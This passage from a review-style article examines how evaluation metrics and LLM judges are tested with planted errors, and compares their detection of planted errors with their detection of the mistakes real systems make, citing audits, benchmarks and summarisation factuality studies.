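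Fixed rules make some of the changes, and a language model writes the others. A separate model checks the changes whose effect depends on meaning and rejects those that don't have the intended effect. The judge then evaluates the accepted versions. Directional tests use only items that had passed or scored above the minimum, since other verdicts cannot get worse.

The three judges in the study are GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They scored MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10 and gave pass/fail verdicts on solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Each range in the table comes from two audits, with different models writing the perturbations.

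| Task and judge | Accuracy | Flips on repeated items | Flips after harmless changes | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54–56% | 2.3–3.2% | 5.7–6.0% | 63–65% |
| MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 4.0–5.3% | 11.7–12.2% | 65–69% |
| MT-Bench, Gemma 3 4B | 50–51% | 0.1–0.5% | 2.4–2.8% | 47–53% |
| GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 41–55% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 0.3% | 0.3–0.6% | 49–68% |
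| GSM8K, Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 0.4–0.7% | 3.6–3.9% | 9–10% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its MT-Bench verdict after about 12% of the harmless changes, but it also changed 4% to 5% of its verdicts in the baseline runs, where nothing had changed. Reordering the rubric had the largest effect, flipping 15.9% of verdicts. One conversation's score fell from 9.5 to 2.0 after this change alone.

A judge that gives the same verdict on repeated runs can still be swayed by harmless changes. In a third task, Search Arena, the judges chose the better of two answers based on web searches. Gemma changed its choice in under 0.5% of repeated runs but in 14% to 16% of cases after a harmless change. On MT-Bench, Gemma was the steadiest judge but also the worst at detecting damage, so it was steady there partly because it failed to notice changes.

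Some of the detections on MT-Bench may be due to chance, because the audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash counted any decrease in score as detection, whereas a flip required a change of more than one point. If a judge gives the same answer eight points half the time and nine points the other half, its baseline is 8.5, and a new score will fall below that half the time even if the judge misses the error. Chance probably had a smaller effect than this in the actual audit, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected none of the answers that broke a format requirement.

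Hassell and colleagues acknowledge that an audit without gold labels measures sensitivity rather than correctness. A judge that consistently applies the wrong standard of quality could still pass every test.

### Worse but still correct

On GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 96% to 98% of the original solutions correctly but detected only 41% to 68% of the damage. These detection rates may be less alarming than they look, because a pass/fail judge can register a small fault only by failing the whole answer, and not every fault justifies that. A judge scoring from 1 to 10 can deduct one point instead.

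The table applies MAWILE's seven directional perturbations to a made-up example. The problem is "A baker fills four trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?" and the solution is "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 30 = 18. There are 18 rolls left."

| Perturbation | Example | Should the solution now fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet requirement | The problem also asks for the number sold per tray | Yes |
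| Partial completion | The last sentence is missing | Doubtful, since "48 − 30 = 18" is still there |
| Format violation | The answer is not in bold, as the user requested | No |
| Unsupported claim | "Most of the rolls were sold before noon" | Probably not |
| Factual inconsistency | "4 × 12 = 46", with the rest unchanged | Yes, if the working counts |
| Requirement omission | "There are fewer than 20 rolls left" replaces the last two sentences | Yes |
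| Over-refusal | "I can't help with that" replaces the solution | Yes |

A planning model chose the perturbations for each dataset, so the GSM8K audit may not include all seven. But the example shows that damage can make a solution worse without making it incorrect. If a third of the damaged solutions were still correct, a judge that assessed correctness perfectly would detect only 67% of the damage, about as much as the best judge in the audit. The detection rates therefore don't estimate how many mathematical errors these judges find.

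Gemma detected about 10% of the damage, which is harder to excuse. The other two judges detected four to seven times as much, and at least some of that damage must have justified a fail.

### The effect of the perturbing model

Hassell and colleagues ran every audit twice with the same types of perturbation, once with Qwen 3.8 Max writing the changes and once with Kimi K3. Switching models shifted the detection rate by 7.5 percentage points on average, but the rate of flips after harmless changes by only 0.5 points. One likely reason is that two paraphrases of a sentence are usually about equally harmless, while two errors of the same type can differ greatly in severity. The validating model checks that the errors are present, but this doesn't ensure that they are equally severe. Flips were also much rarer than detections, so their rate had less room to change.

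Some changes were much larger than the average. On MT-Bench, detection rates changed by 2.5 to 5.6 points. On GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 41.1% with Qwen's errors to 54.9% with Kimi's, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 48.6% to 67.6%. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, since accuracy on the unmodified items, which the perturbing model does not affect, also differed by up to four points.

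A detection rate therefore depends on both the judge and the errors it is tested on. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of 54.9% on Kimi's errors is higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 48.6% on Qwen's, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better whenever both judges were tested on errors from the same model. The three judges ranked in the same order on both tasks, whichever model planted the errors, so comparisons on a shared set of errors are more reliable than the rates themselves.

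### Damaging one of two candidates

MAWILE uses no directional tests for judges that choose between two answers. Suppose answer A has a true quality of 8, answer B has a true quality of 5, and the judge rightly prefers A. An error that lowers A to 7 should leave the preference unchanged, but one that lowers A to 4 should reverse it. To predict the right outcome, the tester needs to know how far apart the two answers were, which usually requires human ratings.

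FBI avoids the problem by comparing an answer with its own damaged copy. *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests judges in several languages, does the same with reference answers, damaging them with five simple rules, such as reordering sentences or changing numbers. One rule appends repeated sentences, which makes the worse text longer and so exposes judges that reward length. But these near-identical pairs are unlike the independent answers that pairwise judges usually compare.

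Even when two answers are independent, damaging the losing answer should still never make it win. Checking this doesn't require knowing how far apart the two answers are in quality. But the test is weak, because a judge that misses the damage entirely will pass.

### Fixed tests and tests made for one judge

Four other projects from 2026 plant errors in different places and check them in different ways. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) offers a fixed set of tests developed at RAND, an American research organisation. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) uses an AI agent to design new tests for each judge. *EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026) rewrites clinical notes, and *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) alters the sources a system uses to write its answers.

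| Project | What changes | How the change is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Reliability Harness | Answers and records of an agent's actions | A language model, with optional human review |
| SANE | Texts, in ways suited to one judge | Majority of three votes by GPT-5.2 |
| EvalSense | Whole clinical notes | No separate check; the level requested is the label |
| Eval-Pair Matrix | Source passages | A language model and an automatic search for traces of the original fact |

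The main directional test in the Judge Reliability Harness is the label flip. RAND's *Reliability Tests*, the documentation for the harness, defines it as rewriting a response so that it contradicts the original but keeps its topic, tone and structure. A harmful response might become benign. A label flip suits pass/fail judges better than a small fault does, because it is meant to change the correct verdict. But contradicting the facts need not change the label. Advice telling a burglar that the back door is the weak point is just as harmful if it names the front door instead. The validating model has to catch such cases.

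Dev and colleagues tested four judges on only about ten items per test. With so few items, a judge with a true accuracy of 80% would get six or fewer right about one time in eight. The table gives the judges' average agreement with the correct labels on three datasets. Persuade contains student essays scored from 1 to 6. For the other two, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response is harmful or unsafe.

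| Change | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated items) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Label flip | not used | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout, such as extra blank lines, affect judges more than paraphrases do. The first row weakens this conclusion because the judges agreed with the labels on only 37.5% of the unchanged Persuade essays, so low agreement after a layout change doesn't show that the layout caused it. On FORTRESS, paraphrases had a larger effect than layout changes. Only the HarmBench results clearly fit the conclusion. MAWILE compares each verdict with the judge's own verdict on the original, which separates the effect of a change from errors that were there before.

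The harness can also damage the record of an AI agent's actions. One model plans a series of edits, and another carries them out step by step so that later messages fit the earlier changes. People had to correct 14 of the 16 damaged records, but only two of the 16 records that the models had tried to improve. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety training of the editing model, GPT-4o, which limited its ability to write harmful behaviour. An editing model can therefore affect which errors a test contains as well as how severe they are.

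A fixed set of tests can also be wrong for a particular judge. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. Ludwick and Hsiao therefore gave an agent, running on Claude Opus 5, a description of a judge and some sample texts. The agent worked out what the judge should be able to do and designed tests for it. For a toxicity judge, it decided that the judge should recognise insults that contain no swear words. It took a neutral summary about a neighbourhood energy programme and added a remark that the residents' association needed its documents "in very large print, with pictures". This addition should not lower the toxicity score.

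An automatically generated test can fail in three ways. The planned change may not suit the judge's criterion, the text may not contain the planned change, or the expected effect may not apply to that text. If A, Z and I stand for success on these three points, the share of usable test cases is

Pr(A) × Pr(Z | A) × Pr(I | A, Z).

Ludwick and Hsiao measured these shares for SANE and the Judge Reliability Harness. They used Claude Opus 5 to make the perturbations in both, with no human review.

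| Condition | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| A: the change suits the criterion | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| Z: the text contains the change | 70.8% | 86.0% |
| I: the expected effect applies | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| All three | 56.8% | 60.6% |

About four in ten planned cases were therefore unusable in each system. SANE's tests were more ambitious and harder to carry out, but there were many more. A type of test counted as valid if at least six of ten sampled cases met all three conditions. Across five judges, SANE had 77 valid types out of 133, and the harness had 21 out of 35. If all ten cases had to meet the conditions, the numbers would be 22 and 14, so much of SANE's lead comes from types of test that produce valid cases only some of the time.

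GPT-5.2 made all these checks, voting three times independently on each. Voting removes random mistakes but not ones the model makes every time. No person checked the tests, but there is indirect evidence for them from FaithBench, a benchmark in which people marked whether summaries were faithful to their sources. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judges twice, by their performance on FaithBench and by the share of faithfulness tests they passed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.852 for SANE's tests and 0.100 for the harness's tests.

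This is the same kind of comparison as Eigler and colleagues' meta-correlation, and it is just as imprecise with few systems. With 11 judges, an approximate 95% confidence interval around 0.100 runs from about −0.5 to 0.7. The harness also had only 55 faithfulness cases, compared with SANE's 165, and most judges passed nearly all of them, so there was little basis for ranking the judges. The SANE result is good evidence that tests without human labels can rank judges well on faithfulness, but the other four criteria had no such comparison.

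### Clinical notes at three levels of damage

Dejl and Pearson applied EvalSense to clinical notes that language models had written from doctor-patient conversations. They then prompted a model to rewrite the notes in one of three ways: as a paraphrase, with small changes to symptoms, test results and treatment, or with changes large enough to alter the clinical interpretation. A good metric should score the paraphrases highest and the notes with large changes lowest.

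The metrics based on language models put the outputs in the expected order almost perfectly. G-Eval, which prompts a language model for a score, had an average correlation of 0.999 with that order when it used Gemma 3 27B and detailed instructions. BERTScore reached 0.431 and ROUGE-2 only 0.049. These low figures fit the earlier tests, in which harmless rewording often lowered scores more than a serious error did.

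No separate check confirmed that the rewrites matched their levels. Mismatches may be rare because the levels are far apart, but the wide gaps also make the test too easy to show which of two good judges is better. With detailed instructions, G-Eval had a correlation of 0.999 using Gemma 3 27B and 0.995 using Llama 3.1 8B, yet the Gemma version rated Gemma's own notes best, while the Llama version rated Qwen3 8B's best.

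Dejl and Pearson suggest giving more weight to the methods that did well on the damaged notes, which would favour Gemma's verdict that Gemma writes the best notes. The test cannot show whether that verdict is biased, because it only compares versions of the same note, and a judge that reliably recognises damage could still prefer its own style when comparing notes by different models.

### Errors planted in the sources

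Selvam and Ghosh designed the Eval-Pair Matrix to look for such favouritism. It concerns systems that answer questions from passages supplied with the question. Selvam and Ghosh had a language model change one fact in the passages rather than in an answer. Three models then wrote new answers from the altered passages, and the same three judged every answer against the original passages. In one passage, a reported 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games in the United States was changed to 35%, and GPT-5.4 repeated the 35% in its answer.

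The planted error is thus part of an answer that a system wrote in the ordinary way. When an error is edited into a finished answer, the editor may miss a second mention of the same fact, and a judge can then notice the contradiction without consulting the source. With this method, the judge usually has to compare the answer with the passages.

Each change to the passages had to keep the grammar and type of the original fact, change the correct answer, appear consistently in all the passages, leave no trace of the original value and contradict the original source. Of 300 sets of passages, 275 met all five conditions. One rejected change replaced "two" with "seventeen" in the phrase "two out of its 19 upgrades", which did not affect the answer to a question about the benefits and risks of investing in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

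The tester has less control over the answers than with direct editing. Just under half adopted the false fact. Others were refusals, mentioned both values or left out the fact. A language model with information about the alteration sorted the answers into these groups. The judges, which did not have this information, flagged an error in 84.6% of the answers that had adopted the false fact.

Selvam and Ghosh found no sign that judges were more likely to miss planted errors in answers from their own model. They compared verdicts on the same answer, so differences in answer quality could not affect the result. The model that had written an answer detected the planted error 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two judges, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +1.7. This result applies to factual errors that judges can check against a source. It is only weak evidence about general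 quality scores, where a judge has more room to reward a familiar style.

The judges also flagged many answers that had avoided the planted error. One reviewer examined 25 of these cases and found no false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different error. One answer avoided the planted error about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the commission with an accounting rule that came from another body. In two other cases, the answer had adopted the false fact after all, and one case was unclear. The automatic label recorded only whether the planted error was present, while the judges were instructed to report any factual error, so correct detections of other errors were counted as false alarms.

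## Planted errors compared with errors that systems really make

A planted error is a useful test only if a metric that catches it also tends to catch the errors that real systems make. He et al. conceded that their synthetic errors cover real ones poorly, but they didn't measure the difference. Summarisation is the best place to measure it, because researchers have both planted factual errors in summaries and labelled the ones that summarisation systems made.

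### Checking a summary against its source

A summary is factually consistent if its source supports everything in it, whether or not the source is right. For example, a news report said that Nyia Parler's quadriplegic son was left in the woods for days, but a summariser called her "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler". *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) uses this example and cites studies that found inconsistencies in up to 30% of machine-written summaries. Metrics for factual consistency are often called checkers.

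Kryściński and colleagues wanted to train a checker but had no labelled data, so they made some with rules. They had noticed that summarisers mostly got names, numbers and pronouns wrong. Their program started each example with a sentence from a news article, so the article supported it by definition. It made inconsistent examples by replacing a name or number with another from the same article, swapping a pronoun, or adding or removing a negation. It made consistent ones by keeping the sentence or paraphrasing it through translation into another language and back. The program produced about a million examples, half of them inconsistent, and the researchers used them to train a BERT model called FactCC.

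The rules take little effort to apply, but the errors they produce are sometimes clumsy. They treat people and places as one group, so "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Even so, FactCC learned to detect some real errors. On 503 sentences from ten summarisers, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent sentences) was 74%, against about 52% for models trained on existing inference and fact-checking data. Most of its mistakes involved common-sense errors, which people spot easily but which are hard to produce with rules.

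### What summarisers get wrong

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compared planted errors with those of real summarisers. It distinguished intrinsic errors, which mix up information from the source, from extrinsic errors, which add something new. On CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles whose summaries stay close to the text, most errors were intrinsic and came from shortening or merging sentences. For example, one summary put two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands" when they were in hospital after a trip there. On XSum, where a single sentence has to summarise a BBC article, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. FactCC's rules for planting errors take replacement names and numbers from the article, so they can't imitate a summariser that invents a name.

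Goyal and Durrett then trained several checkers on planted errors. Some errors came from FactCC's rules, and others from a paraphrasing model's tenth-best paraphrase, which is more likely to contain a mistake than its best one. The table shows the checkers' balanced accuracy on new planted errors of the same kind and on real summaries.

| Data | Source of planted errors | New planted errors | Real summaries |
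|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Rules | 95–96% | 72–77% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% |
| XSum | Rules | 94–96% | 51–54% |
| XSum | Paraphrases | 96–98% | 52–54% |

This evidence is about training data, so its implications for test data are only inferred. On a test made of rule-based swaps, the XSum checkers would have scored nearly perfectly, even though they were almost guessing on real summaries. But they had been trained on the same kind of error. A metric that had never seen the swaps would not have this advantage, so its accuracy on swaps might be much closer to its accuracy on real summaries.

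Real errors can also be unrepresentative. A checker trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries scored 79% on XSum, but no checker trained on those labels exceeded 56% on CNN/DailyMail. Within XSum, leaving out training examples from the summariser being judged made little difference to a checker's performance. The kind of summary seems to have mattered more here than the system that wrote it.

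### Errors written by people

People can plant subtler errors than a program can. For *BUMP* (2022), Ma, Cao and colleagues had crowd workers edit the reference summaries of 200 CNN/DailyMail articles. For half the articles, workers had to introduce one of seven specified types of error with the smallest possible edit, and for the other half they could introduce any single error. The edits had to be plausible and grammatical. For example, one edit changed the lift shaft through which thieves entered a vault from "communal" to "private". The workers produced 693 pairs of original and edited summaries with a specified type of error, and 196 with an error of their own choice. The researchers checked the edits and corrected the error type where necessary.

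FactCC was trained on half a million planted errors, yet it rated the original higher in only 59.5% of the pairs with specified errors and 48.0% of those with freely chosen ones. A metric that is good at detecting one kind of planted error may therefore be poor at detecting another.

The errors workers chose freely also differed from those summarisers make. About 63% of the workers' errors were extrinsic, while Goyal and Durrett found mostly intrinsic errors in machine summaries of the same news data. Some metrics detect extrinsic errors much more easily than intrinsic ones. When the error type was specified, BLEU, with the article as its reference, had a pairwise accuracy of 76% on extrinsic errors and 52% on intrinsic ones, because invented words usually have no match in the article while misplaced words do. A test built from freely chosen errors would therefore overstate how well BLEU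 detects the errors summarisers make.

### Rankings on planted and natural errors

Collections of real summaries rarely pair a summary with a degraded version of itself, so Ma and colleagues used the AUC for the comparison instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent summary scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, and chance performance is 50%. If the summaries of two articles score 0.90 and 0.60, and a planted error lowers them to 0.85 and 0.55, pairwise accuracy is 100%, because each intact summary scores higher than its own damaged version. But the damaged summary at 0.85 scores higher than the intact one at 0.60, so only three of the four comparisons between intact and damaged summaries are right, and the AUC is 75%.

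The table compares BUMP's specified errors with QAGS-C, SummEval and FRANK, three sets of real summaries that people had labelled. FRANK comes from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021). Q² and QuestEval generate questions and compare the answers found in the summary and the source. SummaC estimates whether the summary follows logically from the source.

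| Metric | BUMP, pairwise accuracy | BUMP, AUC | QAGS-C, AUC | FRANK, AUC | SummEval, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | 65.7 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 78.8 |
| QuestEval | 78.6 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 84.0 | 70.1 |
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 60.1 | 80.9 | 86.1 | 73.5 |
| FactCC | 59.5 | 57.2 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| SummaC | 68.4 | 55.9 | 80.9 | 89.1 | 81.7 |
| BLEURT | 74.5 | 55.1 | 71.6 | 82.8 | 66.7 |
| BERTScore | 81.4 | 55.0 | 69.1 | 84.3 | 77.2 |

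Every metric had a lower AUC on the planted errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that errors written by people are harder to detect than errors made by machines. The design explains at least part of this, because changing one word shifts a score very little compared with how much scores vary between articles, while a real summary can contain several errors. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that some reference summaries may have been inconsistent before the edit. Such inconsistencies would lower the AUC more than pairwise accuracy.

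The order of the metrics changed too. SummaC was first on FRANK and SummEval but fifth of seven on BUMP, and QuestEval was last on QAGS-C but second on BUMP. The next table gives Spearman correlations between the rankings, calculated from the published AUC values.

| | QAGS-C | FRANK | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUMP, specified errors | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| BUMP, free choice | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
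| QAGS-C | | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| FRANK | | | 0.71 |

Metrics rank differently on planted and natural errors, but their rankings also differ somewhat among the three natural sets. With only seven metrics, none of the correlations between these rankings is statistically significant. Removing just one metric, QuestEval, raises the correlation between the rankings on BUMP's specified errors and on QAGS-C from 0.40 to 0.90.

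### One checker on both kinds of error

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, planted errors in real summaries and tested six checkers on the summaries before and after. They replaced words with antonyms, edited numbers and swapped names. They also removed clauses and phrases, which should leave a sentence consistent. In a check of 50 sentences for each kind of change, 90% to 98% of the labels were right.

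FactCC's accuracy was 86% on the 503 sentences from its own test set and 13% on the versions with antonyms. These figures are hard to compare directly because 441 of the original sentences were consistent, whereas all those with antonyms counted as inconsistent. A checker that called everything consistent would score 88% on the originals and 0% on the antonyms. The ranking of the six checkers nearly reverses between the two sets, with a Spearman correlation of −0.77, probably because checkers that tend to accept sentences do better on the originals and worse on the antonyms.

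Comparing only the inconsistent sentences is fairer. FactCC's published accuracy and balanced accuracy together imply that it detected roughly 58% of the real errors in this set, but only 13% of the planted antonyms, which were absent from its training data. Its accuracy was 87% on exchanged names, which resemble its training data. Planted errors can therefore be harder or easier to detect than real ones, depending on what the checker was trained on.

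Chen and colleagues also retrained FactCC with about 35,000 extra examples made with their own changes. Accuracy on the antonyms rose from 9% to 80%, but accuracy on the original sentences stayed at 88%. There were only 62 real errors, so a few more detections and a few more false alarms could have cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Still, a developer can evidently fix a metric's failure on planted errors without visibly improving its accuracy on real output.

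### LLM judges and unprompted errors

Researchers who test LLM judges often plant errors, as Doddapaneni and colleagues did for FBI. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that artificial mistakes cannot test error detection in realistic settings. Its benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and any errors in them are the models' own. The models had to write mathematics problems that met several requirements, check claims against evidence, and answer questions that might rest on a false assumption. Experts found errors in about 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama 2's.

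Twelve models then judged whether each response contained an error. The table shows the share of faulty responses that the human experts and two of the models detected. The GPT-4 judge is a newer version than the one that wrote the responses.

| Task | Author of the response | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing problems | GPT-4 | 60% | 36% | 82% |
| Writing problems | Llama 2 70B | 87% | 73% | 97% |
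| Checking claims | GPT-4 | 12% | 39% | 96% |
| Checking claims | Llama 2 70B | 55% | 33% | 100% |
| Answering questions | GPT-4 | 13% | 26% | 86% |
| Answering questions | Llama 2 70B | 62% | 13% | 100% |

GPT-4 caught far fewer of its own errors than of Llama's. Claude 3 Opus caught more of GPT-4's errors than of Llama's on the last two tasks, so GPT-4 probably didn't miss its own errors there just because they were subtler. This suggests that a judge overlooks mistakes it would make itself. Selvam and Ghosh found no such effect with false facts planted in the sources. The two results are compatible, because a judge may repeat a natural error if it shares the misunderstanding behind it, but a planted fact doesn't come from a model's misunderstanding.

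ReaLMistake's errors are not entirely natural, because Kamoi and colleagues chose tasks that are difficult for models and had GPT-4 insert false details into some of the questions. The benchmark also has no planted errors in the responses, so it can't show how well the same judges would detect them.

In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) compare planted errors with real ones in a system that answers questions by querying a database. The system uses several checks, some by an LLM judge, to decide whether to show or withhold an answer. The judge-based checks withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors, but the overall score withheld only 43.7% of the answers with real errors. Venkat and Anjali conclude that tests with planted errors overstate how well the system detects real ones.

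Checks that catch the planted failures may still miss real ones, because each planted failure is the kind that a particular check was built to catch. Real wrong answers often come from valid queries that use the wrong column or definition. In one illustrative example, a query counts a state's sites using a location column that nobody fills in any more, and returns 2 instead of 213.

### Plausible errors can still be unrepresentative

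When asked for realistic errors, a language model can produce ones that look real individually but are less varied as a group than real errors. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 164 of 196 synthetic submissions for real students' work, and they rated the synthetic errors as more plausible than the students' errors (4.27 against 3.78). But 68% of the synthetic errors fell into two categories, while the students' errors were more varied and messier. Someone who inspects planted errors one by one can miss this difference.

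*RealMath-Eval* (2026) found a similar difference in mathematics. Errors by language models formed tighter clusters than errors by people, which the paper gives as a reason why judges struggle with human solutions. This weakness is serious in a judge that grades students. If the judge grades other models, the relevant comparison is between planted errors and those models' own errors, rather than human ones.

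In a narrow task, planted errors can match natural ones closely. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 faulty multiplications by a model and drew 10,000 planted errors for each. Nearly all the model's own errors appeared word for word among the planted ones. The planted errors were meant for training, but errors planted to test a metric could be checked the same way. Exact matching would not work for summaries, because they can go wrong in too many ways.

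### Why plant errors anyway

One argument for planting errors is that rare but serious errors hardly appear in natural samples. FactCC's test set has 62 inconsistent sentences, so a type that makes up 5% of errors would appear about three times. If one output in 1,000 reversed a negation, finding 50 examples would take about 50,000 outputs. Checking them at six minutes each, the time ReaLMistake's annotators needed per response, would take 5,000 hours. By contrast, BUMP used planted errors to make at least 76 pairs for each of its seven specified error types from 100 articles.

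*EnterpriseRAG* (2026), which tests how models answer from retrieved documents that contradict each other, had only 27 natural conflicts and added 282 synthetic ones. Five models recognised both kinds about equally well, with a difference of 0.038 that was not significant. The study calls the results equivalent, but it allowed a margin of 0.2, or 20 percentage points of accuracy. With 27 cases and a true rate of 80%, chance alone can move the measured rate by up to 15 points either way. The result is encouraging for planted errors, but it concerns models that answer questions, not evaluation metrics, and 27 natural cases are too few to reveal a moderate difference.

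The other argument is that only a planted error isolates one cause. In BUMP, SummaC scored the original higher in 76% of pairs where the wrong name or noun came from the article, but in only 47% of those with a wrong pronoun or similar reference. That weakness would be hard to find in a set of natural summaries, each with several errors and its own style. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applies the same principle to LLM judges, planting one type of error in each item, such as one reversed causal relation.

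Rule-based edits are also easier to check. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test in Turkish and English whose wrong answers came from a language model. A limit on output length had cut some of them to a few words. This truncation made one judge's accuracy seem to differ by 32 points between the languages, and the false difference persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 items. When wrong answers are made by rule-based edits, a simple string comparison with the correct answer exposes such a fault. The comparison can confirm that the text contains the intended edit, but it can't show whether any system would make the same mistake.

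A tester can also isolate a cause without planting an error, by correcting a real one. This leaves two nearly identical texts, one of them with a mistake that a system really made. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* compares how metrics' scores change after factual corrections and after harmless edits, and some metrics' scores changed more after the harmless ones. Someone still has to find the errors before correcting them, so this method suits common errors better than rare ones.
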